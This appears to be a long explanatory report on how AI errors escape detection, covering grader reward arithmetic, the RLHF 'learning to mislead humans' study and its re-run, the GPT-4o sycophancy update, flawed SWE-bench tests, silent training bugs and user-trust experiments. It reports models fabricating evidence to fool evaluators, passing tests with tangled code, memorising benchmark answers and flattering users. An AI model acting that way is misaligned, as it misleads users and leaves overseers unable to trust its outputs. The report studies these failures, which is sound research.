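Developers build each new model partly from judgments about earlier ones. They use graders' scores to guide its training, use benchmark results to help choose which version to release, and train it to imitate some of the old model's answers. If nobody catches an error at one of these points, the developer in effect treats it as a success. Faults in the training software can also go unnoticed because the usual charts look normal.

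### Rewarding errors that the grader misses

Suppose a model faces a question to which its best guess is right with probability 0.3. In training, an accepted answer earns 1, a caught error earns −1, and admitting ignorance earns 0.5. The grader accepts every right answer and catches a share d of the wrong ones. The average reward for guessing is then

0.3 + 0.7 × [(1 − d) − d] = 1 − 1.4d.

| Grader's detection rate, d | Average reward for guessing | Reward for "I don't know" |
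|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.40 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 36% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Training therefore rewards guessing unless d exceeds about 36%. Graders who caught a third of errors, as the physicians in Biro's experiment did, would give the guess an average score of 0.53. Even an answer that is never right would score higher than "I don't know" if graders caught fewer than a quarter of such answers.

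Training also affects how the model presents wrong answers. Suppose its guesses are right 30% of the time, and each guess earns 1 if graders accept it and −1 if they catch an error. Graders catch 80% of wrong guesses that the model states plainly, but only 20% of those it supports with invented evidence. A plain guess then earns −0.12 on average, and an embellished one earns 0.72. A model that would otherwise have admitted ignorance therefore learns to embellish. Its average reward goes up, even though it answers 70% of these questions wrongly and graders miss 80% of those errors.

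### An experiment with human evaluators

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their judgments, and training steers the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to miss a certain kind of mistake, the reward model will probably miss it too.

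Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this makes errors harder to catch. They trained two models, both small by today's standards. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. For the stories, they tried one reward model trained on ratings of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They based the reward for programs on passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests.

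People then judged outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each story question, with the story in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
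|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose, but accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers that readers caught (d) fell from 59% to 35% with the first reward model and from 53% to 30% with the second. The students' detection rate fell from 70% to 52%, even though they spent slightly longer on each program after the training.

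The trained models produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. They also wrote tangled programs that passed the students' tests. One such program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

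### What re-running the experiment revealed

The study's setup had serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-ran the story experiment with the original code and found that it cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model's input left out the story entirely, so it could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded.

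They discovered this because each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then checked the original team's published starting model and found that it answered B in 88.5% of cases, which that team had not known. The bias becomes obvious only when someone counts the letters. A person reading the arguments one at a time could easily miss it, because each argument supports the letter it comes with.

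Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the missing text restored and a newer base model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the new model but removed the text again, accuracy was barely above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model could not learn to be accurate, but the base model also affected whether training made it less accurate.

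An earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes the original team's reply. They argue that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model simulates raters who have no time to read it. That situation is realistic, but their paper did not mention either restriction.

The critics re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers from their corrected model would also be more convincing. The original result is best read as evidence of what can happen when a grader cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. It does not show that ordinary RLHF has the same effect, or has it to the same degree.

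*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, a 48% increase. On a benchmark about marketplace products, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On a benchmark of political neutrality, the increases ranged from about 4% to 10%. Ratings and misleading language can therefore rise together, but the comparison does not show how many false statements the evaluators missed.

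### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users find it hard to recognise a flattering answer as a fault. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably added to the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the general process, in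 which preferences in the rating data bias the reward and so shift the model's behaviour.

Before the launch, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

- Its standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. A small group of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy in this round of testing.
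- OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable numbers and went ahead with the release. Two days after completing it, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first account, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

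Users did not detect many of the errors in individual answers. A user who gives a thumbs-up to an answer that flatters her has not recognised the flattery as a fault, and her rating then rewards it. The trial with users could not correct this bias, because it relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward. However, OpenAI also failed to act on a warning. The testers had not identified the problem precisely enough for anyone to fix it, but their doubts were a reason to delay the release and investigate. OpenAI has since called the launch the wrong decision.

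The company called its explanation of the cause an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people, but they distinguish user feedback from the paid annotators' feedback that RLHF usually relies on.

OpenAI has since added evaluations for sycophancy and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. This sycophancy was strong enough for the company to confirm within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, and a weaker tendency to agree with users could have affected all of them for much longer before anyone was sure of it.

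### Flawed tests and answer keys

A developer can also make a model worse by trusting a faulty evaluation. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model receives a problem description and the existing code, and its solution passes if it satisfies hidden tests. Before OpenAI published the set in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each problem to remove faulty ones.

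Many faults remained after that review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of them, or about 82.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description did not specify. For example, one problem's tests covered three bugs when its description covered only one.

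The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the benchmark. A programmer who solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so little room for genuine improvement remained.

Models can pass a flawed test if they have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. In one case, the model's reasoning included information from the project's release notes about a setting that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention. OpenAI also tested models from Anthropic and Google and found that all of them could reproduce the original solution or details of the description for some problems.

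A developer who relied on this benchmark could choose the wrong model. Suppose one candidate solves 80% of the 418 other problems and none of the 82 flawed ones, for a score of 67%. A second candidate solves only 75% of the 418 but has memorized the answers to 31 of the flawed ones, so it scores 69% despite being worse at programming. The audit does not show that any company made this mistake, but developers routinely reported the score when they released a model, and OpenAI used the benchmark to track dangerous capabilities.

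The auditors selected problems that a strong model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. That selection also limited the kind of flaw they could find. Problems whose tests reject correct solutions were likely to be audited, because those tests make the model fail. If a test accepts wrong solutions, the model passes more often, so most such tests would be among the 362 problems that nobody audited. Tests that accept wrong solutions matter more for undetected errors, because a developer who uses them in training rewards faulty code.

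OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too and found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public problems.

### How strong is the case for "evaluation blindness"?

Bajaj argues that flawed benchmarks, misleading rewards and unmonitored products are the same problem, because in each case the measurements look normal while the system is failing. This is a useful way to think about them, but there is only weak evidence of how common the problem is.

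Bajaj classifies 19 of 36 public incidents (53%) as silent. The category includes incidents that users reported, so people caught some of these errors even though monitoring did not. Five of the 19 are evaluation failures, which are silent by definition. Without these, the figure is 14 of 31 (45%). A second annotator agreed with Bajaj on the type of failure in all 20 incidents they both labelled, but the comparison did not cover whether a failure was silent.

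Bajaj's main example from training is the bug in a widely used library. It affected a ratio that adjusts how strongly training holds a model to its original behaviour. According to Bajaj, the code used an average over the whole answer when it should have used a separate value for each token, and the training charts looked healthy throughout. However, the paper includes no charts from an affected run, and the title of the fix, as Bajaj cites it, describes the opposite change, from separate values to an average. The example shows that such bugs can exist, but not how this one affected any model.

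The paper also proposes a "failure budget", a limit on failures per 1,000 requests, weighted by severity. In its example, a credit-assessment system has two failures with a combined weight of 5 in 100,000 requests. That is 0.05 per 1,000, or 5% of the allowed maximum of 1, but the table shows 50% and a warning. More importantly, the budget counts only observed failures, so undetected errors never use any of it.

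### Silent faults in the training run

During training, developers watch the loss most closely, a number that falls as the model's predictions get closer to the training examples. The loss can fall even when the software is training the model incorrectly.

A training error went unnoticed for days in BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that trained for three and a half months on 384 chips. The chips were supposed to hold matching copies of some of the model's weights (the numbers it learns), but the copies diverged while the loss looked normal. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team took ten days to notice the fault and another four to diagnose and fix it. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes other faults that give no clear signal, including silent data corruption, in which hardware produces wrong values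 without reporting an error.

Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to detect such faults early. It examines programs that train models correctly, infers rules that hold throughout, and checks whether they also hold in a new run. For BLOOM, a suitable rule would be that matching copies of a weight stay equal. TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real errors within one training step, while existing methods caught two, according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). It also found six previously unknown bugs in popular training libraries. Somebody had eventually discovered all 20 test errors, so the detection rate for undiscovered errors may be lower.

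Rules from existing training programs may miss a fault in the code for a new kind of model. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that instead compares each part of training with an independent reference, such as the model's official files or a separate calculation. For example, to test whether software saves a model correctly, Plumbline runs one training step with the learning rate set to zero. This step should not change the weights, so the saved weights must match the originals exactly.

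Between September and October 2026, the system found 61 problems in three training frameworks and five models. Thirty-two were silent, and at least 16 of those occurred in runs that passed Plumbline's own checks for stable training. Some of the silent ones were serious:

- GLM-5.3-Flash did not learn to end its replies, because the software left the token that marks the end out of the training targets.
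- The software loaded parts of gpt-oss-20b with rows and columns swapped. The tables of numbers were square, so they still fitted. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it then fell and the run appeared stable.
- In another run, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a training step stayed the same, although the loss looked normal. Storing weights in a low-precision format can lose small updates in this way.

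Comparisons with references first revealed 29 of the 32 silent problems. Without such a comparison, a developer might see only a slightly disappointing model and blame the data or the training method. In the RLHF experiment, for example, the truncated stories made it look as if training on human preferences could not improve accuracy.

Plumbline could also miss smaller faults, because one of its checks raises an alarm only when the difference from the reference is more than four times the normal variation. In the runs that Amazon examined, sound steps stayed at or below 3.44 times, and the faulty steps that failed the check were at 4.35 times or more. Plumbline could not check the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash because it had no trusted implementation to compare them with. Wen, Wang and colleagues also did not measure how much worse each fault would have made a finished model, or how many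 released models contain such faults.

### Errors in model-written training data

Developers also use existing models to write training examples for new ones. OpenAI says it fine-tunes its models on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. If any of those answers contain unnoticed errors, the new model may learn those errors. This is an inference from how training works, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

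Suppose an old model writes 100,000 answers, 10% of them wrong, and a checker removes 60% of the wrong ones. That leaves 94,000 answers, of which 4,000 (4.3%) are wrong. Running the same checker again would help little, because it has already accepted all 4,000. A second checker that also caught 60% of the errors it saw would reduce them to 1,600, but AI checkers often miss the same errors, so it might catch fewer.

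Repeated errors are probably the most likely to carry over. If 1,000 answers give the same outdated notice period for ending a tenancy, the new model will be trained on that figure repeatedly, whereas 1,000 unrelated errors would contain no consistent mistake to learn. The repeated error may also survive testing, since a developer who grades the new model with the old one will find the outdated figure marked correct.

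Errors can also reach later models indirectly, through published work. A later model may train on scientific papers that contain invented citations and learn to treat the cited works as real. If it then repeats one of these citations, it could point readers to a published paper as the source, making the error look better supported than when it first appeared.

When someone discovers such an error, fixing the old model still leaves copies of the error in the next model's training data. The developer also has to find and remove those examples, which is much easier if she has recorded which model wrote each one.

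## What do undetected errors do to user trust?

People judge a system mainly by the errors they notice. Suppose someone uses a system 200 times, and it makes errors in 5% of its outputs, of which she catches 20%. She can expect to see two errors, and may conclude that the system is right 99% of the time. The true figure is 95%, and about eight errors remain in work she has already relied on. About 13% of users in her position would, by chance, see no errors.

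Suppose a system makes errors at rate e and a user detects a fraction d of them. If she counts every output she did not question as correct, she will estimate the system's reliability as 1 − e·d, when it is really 1 − e. She therefore overestimates it by e(1 − d), the residual (undetected) error rate.

| Share of errors she catches, d | Errors seen in 200 uses | Reliability she infers | Errors left in her work |
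|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 99% | 8 |
| 60% | 6 | 97% | 4 |
| 100% | 10 | 95% | 0 |

The system is the same in every row. A user who starts checking more carefully will think it has got worse. A user who trusts it after a smooth start will probably check less, see fewer errors and trust it even more.

### When nobody confirms the right answer

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much people learn about a chatbot's accuracy from talking to it. Psychology students first answered 30 hard two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of them with a chatbot running GPT-4.5 and answered those again. On the first four, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always argued against the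 student's initial answer.

The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the right answer after each conversation, but the 128 other students in Experiment 2 did not. Each student's fifth question was one they had felt unsure about, and the chatbot's position on it was right for about half of the students.

Experiment 3 was a harder test, in which 420 students were randomly assigned to receive feedback or no feedback. This time the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the chatbot was always wrong about it. The table shows how many students ended up with the chatbot's answer.

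| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments 1 and 2: always right | 95% | 90% |
| Experiments 1 and 2: right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Experiments 1 and 2: always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: always right | 67% | 38% |
| Experiment 3: always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who received feedback followed the accurate chatbot much more than the inaccurate one. Without feedback, the chatbot's accuracy made no significant difference to how often students followed it, even in Experiment 3, where the inaccurate chatbot did slightly better. Trust also started high, and students without feedback followed the chatbot about as often at the end as at the beginning.

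When the chatbot disagreed with the students who got no feedback on one of the first four questions of Experiment 2, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They rejected nearly half of the false answers, but still followed the inaccurate chatbot on the last question as readily as everyone else followed the accurate one. A user may need to know that an answer was wrong, not just disagree with it, before she trusts the next one less. If so, the 200-use example is optimistic, because it assumes that she learns from every error she notices.

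Feedback also has a drawback, because users who have verified a system's good record are more likely to miss its next error. In Experiment 3, two thirds of the students who had watched the chatbot get four questions right then let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been almost sure of.

Earlier experiments had found that people could judge human advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues explain that in one experiment, participants estimated the dates of historical events and could tell that an adviser who placed the US Constitution in 1450 was unreliable. A choice between two answers offers fewer such clues, and a chatbot can argue for the wrong one at length. In Experiment 3, students adopted the chatbot's answer 42% of the time after a conversation, but only 17% when it just stated an answer.

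These percentages will not carry over to ordinary use, because the participants were students, the researchers chose questions that people find difficult, and they told the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible, with false claims if necessary. No commercial chatbot is wrong every time, which makes the result without feedback more worrying. Students who could not distinguish 0% accuracy from 100% would be very unlikely to distinguish 95% from 99%.

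### How much trust does a visible error cost?

The best-known experiments on trust after an error predate chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast how well business students would do, or how many airline passengers would leave each US state. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy, and chose whether to base it on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's (usually their own). Before choosing, some saw the model make 10 or 15 forecasts along with the true results. Others saw a person's forecasts, both sets or neither.

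People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies. Of those who saw both the model's and a person's forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, yet this group was still among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Seeing a person's forecasts, which were worse than the model's, did not reliably reduce confidence in the person.

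The size of the effect varied a good deal between studies. The test statistics that Dietvorst and colleagues report imply a correlation of 0.38 between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model in the first study, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The model made about half as much error as people did on the airline task, which may be why people forgave it more easily. The airline participants also came from an online marketplace for paid tasks rather than a university laboratory.

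Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied how a run of errors affects user trust. Participants saw 60 questions about fictional subjects, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence level. They decided whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision and then found out if they were correct. The AI answered about 70% of the questions correctly, and its answers were normally more likely to be right when its confidence was higher. For one group, however, the AI gave wrong answers with high confidence to all of questions 11 to 15.

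The group that saw the five confident errors bet about 5 cents per question on average, compared with 7 cents for the control group. Their decisions were correct 78% of the time, compared with 89% for the control group. In a follow-up with different numbers of errors, people who had seen five were still betting less after question 40 than those who had seen none (5.3 cents against 6.8), even though they had become almost as good at telling right answers from wrong ones (90% against 92%).

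| Confident errors seen | Change in bets just after the errors | Average bet after question 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8¢ |
| 1 | −0.5¢ (not significant) | 6.4¢ |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ |
| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.3¢ |
| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.8¢ |

One confident error had no clear effect, and the bets fell no further after five. This looks more like caution than giving up on the AI. The bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI, because participants could bet that an answer was wrong. Someone may bet low because they no longer trust the confidence figure or their own reading of it.

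Over a longer period, an error may affect trust less than the successes around it. In an experiment described in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people trusted the AI less on the task after it had misled them, but those who saw the outcomes generally came to trust it more, because it was usually accurate. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so the finding needs a proper test.

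People do not always prefer human judgment. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) describe mixed findings: people preferred their friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes, but did not consistently prefer human judgment on other tasks. In a fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, even though they received feedback. A good record also helped the chatbots more than it helped the human advisers. Some of the difference may come from comparing chatbots that argue for their advice with statistical models that only supply a number.

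People also tolerate an imperfect system better if they can change its output. This is the main finding of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), in which participants could modify an algorithm's forecasts, even if only slightly. Users of language models can nearly always edit the output, which may make them more forgiving of errors they have seen but doesn't help with errors they haven't noticed.

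### Errors discovered late

A user who learns in June that an answer she accepted in January was wrong has reason to doubt every answer she has accepted since, as well as her own checking. Had she caught the error immediately, she would only have had to revise what she expected of the next answer.

She has good reason to lose more trust over the January error, even if it was no more serious. The user who saw two errors in 200 uses might consider two explanations. Either the system errs 1.1% of the time and she catches 90% of the errors, or it errs 5% of the time and she catches 20%. Under both explanations she would catch an error in about 1% of outputs, so catching one more doesn't help her tell which is true. But if she picks an old answer that she had accepted, rechecks it and finds it wrong, the odds shift towards the second explanation by a factor of about 36, because accepted answers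 are wrong 4% of the time under the second explanation and 0.11% under the first.

Acting on the discovery can also require a lot of time. Rechecking 198 accepted answers at five minutes each would take her 16 and a half hours. She would find about eight errors if she missed none this time. Some of those answers will already have gone to colleagues or clients. If she doesn't recheck them, she has to keep using work that she knows probably contains errors.

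Who finds the error may also matter. When the system or its developer discloses it, the user learns that somebody else is checking, but when she or a third party uncovers it, she learns that the developer either missed it or kept quiet about it. The second case would presumably damage trust more, but the experiments above can't confirm this. Participants in the Dietvorst, Dhuliawala and Jones experiments learned the truth from the researchers either moments after a forecast or answer, or not until the researchers had finished measuring their trust. The experiments therefore did not test how people react to an error that they have already acted on, or that someone has hidden from them.

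*Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), a paper on chatbot error messages, cites research suggesting that failing to explain an error can damage trust, and that users may interpret a chatbot's silence afterwards as withdrawal. It also cites work on human relationships in which a good repair sometimes deepened trust. In these cases both parties already know about the error, so a chatbot that tells users about an error they missed might affect trust differently.

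*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) includes a small example of users learning about errors from a third party. The researchers surveyed users about how their experience of hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) had affected their trust. A few users had not known that models hallucinate, and the researchers think they probably lost trust during the survey, when they saw its example. Before then, they had presumably used chatbots for some time with no reason to wonder which answers were invented.

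### Low trust and heavy use

In surveys, many people say they don't trust AI but use it anyway. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66% use AI regularly, but only 46% are willing to trust it. In the same survey, 66% said they rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% said they make mistakes in their work because of AI.

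The 56% figure can include only mistakes that someone noticed. A respondent who doesn't know that her report contains an invented statistic will truthfully answer that AI has caused no mistakes in her work. Careful checkers may even report more mistakes than careless ones. The share of people whose work contains an AI error could therefore be well above 56%, but a survey can't measure how far above.

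Software developers show a similar pattern. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that the share who trust the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. Over the same period, the share who used or planned to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84%.

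Users' trust in a tool can fall even as the tool improves. Suppose a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 6% while developers learn what to look for and go from catching 30% of the errors to 70%. They now see errors in 4.2% of outputs instead of 3%, so they may trust the tool less, even though undetected errors have fallen from 7% of outputs to 1.8%. Nobody has shown that this happened in 2025, but the survey figures are compatible with it.

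People who use AI more also trust it more. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted it in the 2025 survey, compared with 30% of weekly users. Daily users may have learned where the tools work well. They may also have used them hundreds of times without seeing anything wrong, as in the 200-use example, or they may use them daily because they already trusted them. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

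Libnanews' *Developers* reports that almost half of respondents to the 2026 survey trust AI when they can easily verify its work, and only 6.6% trust it for important decisions. The survey asked about trust under particular conditions, so the answers don't show whether overall trust has changed since 2025. Our World in Data points out that the question about use changed as well. The survey had 30,903 valid responses, but they came from volunteers whom Stack Overflow recruited largely through its own site, blog and mailing list.

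Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, regards developers' scepticism as an important safeguard as agents become more autonomous, according to *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT. But scepticism is a safeguard only if it leads developers to check the code. Another @IT article, *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), describes a survey of more than 1,100 developers in which 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's shared record). If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% did not fully trust the code and sometimes committed it unchecked. Sonar, which ran the survey, sells code-checking software, so it has an interest in this result.

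There are several reasons why someone might rely on output she doesn't trust:

- General doubt doesn't identify the wrong answer. A user who knows that one output in 20 is wrong still has no reason to suspect this one more than the last.
- Checking may not be worth the time. If a check takes five minutes and always finds the error, and one answer in 20 is wrong, she spends 100 minutes on checks for every error she finds. If an error would cost her only half an hour, she is right not to check.
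- She may know that the system is often wrong and still find its argument convincing. Students without feedback in Experiment 2 rated the always-wrong chatbot as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), then followed both about equally.

The second reason can justify relying on a system with a known error rate, but most users know only the rate of errors they have seen. The woman who saw two errors in 200 outputs would estimate that it takes 500 minutes of checking to find each error. So she would skip worthwhile checks when an error would waste between 100 and 500 minutes of her time.

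### Too much trust, or too little?

Users may trust an AI system too much while its errors go undetected. Once they learn of an error, they may stop using the system even if it is still better than the alternative.

The evidence for excess trust in language models is stronger. Jones and colleagues found in two experiments, one with random assignment to feedback, that people who never learned the right answers did not discount a chatbot that was always wrong. Nearly all of Biro's physicians judged the AI-drafted replies trustworthy after overlooking most of the planted errors. Both studies were artificial, but both indicate that people feel confident in a system when they haven't noticed its errors.

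Experiments provide good evidence of blanket distrust toward statistical forecasts, but weaker evidence of it toward chatbots. Dietvorst and colleagues made participants choose one forecaster and stick with it, so participants could not choose to use the model only most of the time. Dhuliawala's participants could adjust their bets, and they reduced them by less than a third. In Experiment 1, after four wrong answers with feedback, 61% of students still followed the chatbot on a question they were unsure about. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% of users said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

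That 31% is not trivial, and people who gave up AI altogether would be less likely to appear in a survey of its users. Many users also seem to become selective. The researchers describe people who trust a chatbot with everyday questions but not with important ones, or with questions in fields they know nothing about. This is sensible, but a user who has seen errors only in fields she knows may still trust the system too much elsewhere.

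Experiments have measured how much money people lose by trusting a system too little. The five confident errors reduced what Dhuliawala's participants earned from 5.2 cents per question to 4.0, a loss of 23%. In Dietvorst's first study, participants would have earned an average of $1.38 by relying on human forecasts, 22% less than the $1.78 they would have earned by relying on the model's. The harm from excess trust is harder to measure outside an experiment because it comes from errors nobody has found. It can also be much greater than these participants' losses, since a missed case of ketoacidosis could kill a child.

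Excess trust can also make the later loss of trust larger. Someone who believes a system is 99% reliable and then learns of several old errors can lose more trust than someone who expected 95% from the start. The low bets after five confident errors show how slowly trust can return, even when the system works properly again and users see the result of every answer. Outside the laboratory, users rarely see those results, so they might stay wary for much longer, or return to their old level of trust because they again notice no errors. The experiments were too short to show which happens.

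### Does a postmortem restore trust?

Companies that publish postmortems generally hope to win back users, but the experiments here do not test whether postmortems do this. The closest evidence comes from *When Robots Say No* (2025), in which people's trust in a robot fell sharply after the robot broke it. Later, people who had received an explanation gave the robot an average trust score of 7.89, close to its starting level, while those who had received none gave it 6.21 (p = 0.026).

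That supports explaining a failure, but everyone in the robot experiment had seen what went wrong, and the robot explained it during the same encounter. A company usually publishes its explanation weeks later, and some of its readers never noticed a problem. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, for example, confirmed to users who had already complained that they were right. Many others learned from it that work they had already accepted might contain errors, which could reasonably have lowered their trust.

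A postmortem that gives precise dates and symptoms can reduce the harm of late discovery. A user who relied on 200 answers over a year, 15 of them during the affected weeks, could recheck those 15 first. But if the fault affected only a small share of requests, and the company doesn't tell users which ones, she still can't know whether any of the 15 were bad.

A detailed technical account can also address whether errors were honest mistakes or deliberate, which users can't determine for themselves. In Jones's first experiment, students who received feedback and had dealt with a chatbot that was always wrong thought it about equally likely that it had made honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that somebody had told it to mislead them (5.9). It had in fact been told to mislead them. A detailed account makes an innocent explanation more credible, but most readers can't verify it, and they may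 believe it less if the company has to publish another account a few months later.

Higher trust is the wrong measure of a postmortem's success. A postmortem that persuades users a 95% reliable system is 99% reliable restores their trust but leaves them worse off. Teaching users to recognise a kind of error they used to miss may make them safer, both because they catch more errors and because they trust the system less.

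## What can users do about errors they cannot foresee?

The usual advice is to learn where a tool fails, then avoid those cases or check them with extra care. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) calls this knowledge a mental model, with which the user sorts every input into those she trusts the AI to get right and those she doesn't. A user with a perfect mental model would accept every correct output and check every wrong one.

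Users build their mental models of an AI system from limited experience, and they learn only from the errors they notice. Even a user who noticed every error could foresee new ones only if the errors followed a lasting pattern that she could recognise.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system's usefulness depends on both its average quality and whether users can find the areas where it is reliable. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 documents and gets 50 wrong. If all 50 are among the 100 handwritten ones, a user who knows this can find every error by checking those 100. If the errors are scattered at random, checking 100 documents will find about five.

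### Easy questions are not a safe area

People tend to assume that a system that can do hard tasks can also do easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this assumption on 32 models, the best of which was GPT-4. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information. They rated the difficulty of each item using people's estimates of how likely an average person was to fail it, and worded each kind of request in 15 ways.

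Harder items produced more errors, so a user's sense of difficulty is a rough guide to where errors are likely. But the models also failed some of the easiest items. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, and it was almost perfect only on easy science questions. The earliest models could not add 20 and 183, so nobody used them for sums. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, which gave people a reason to rely on them, but they might still get 3,913 + 92 wrong.

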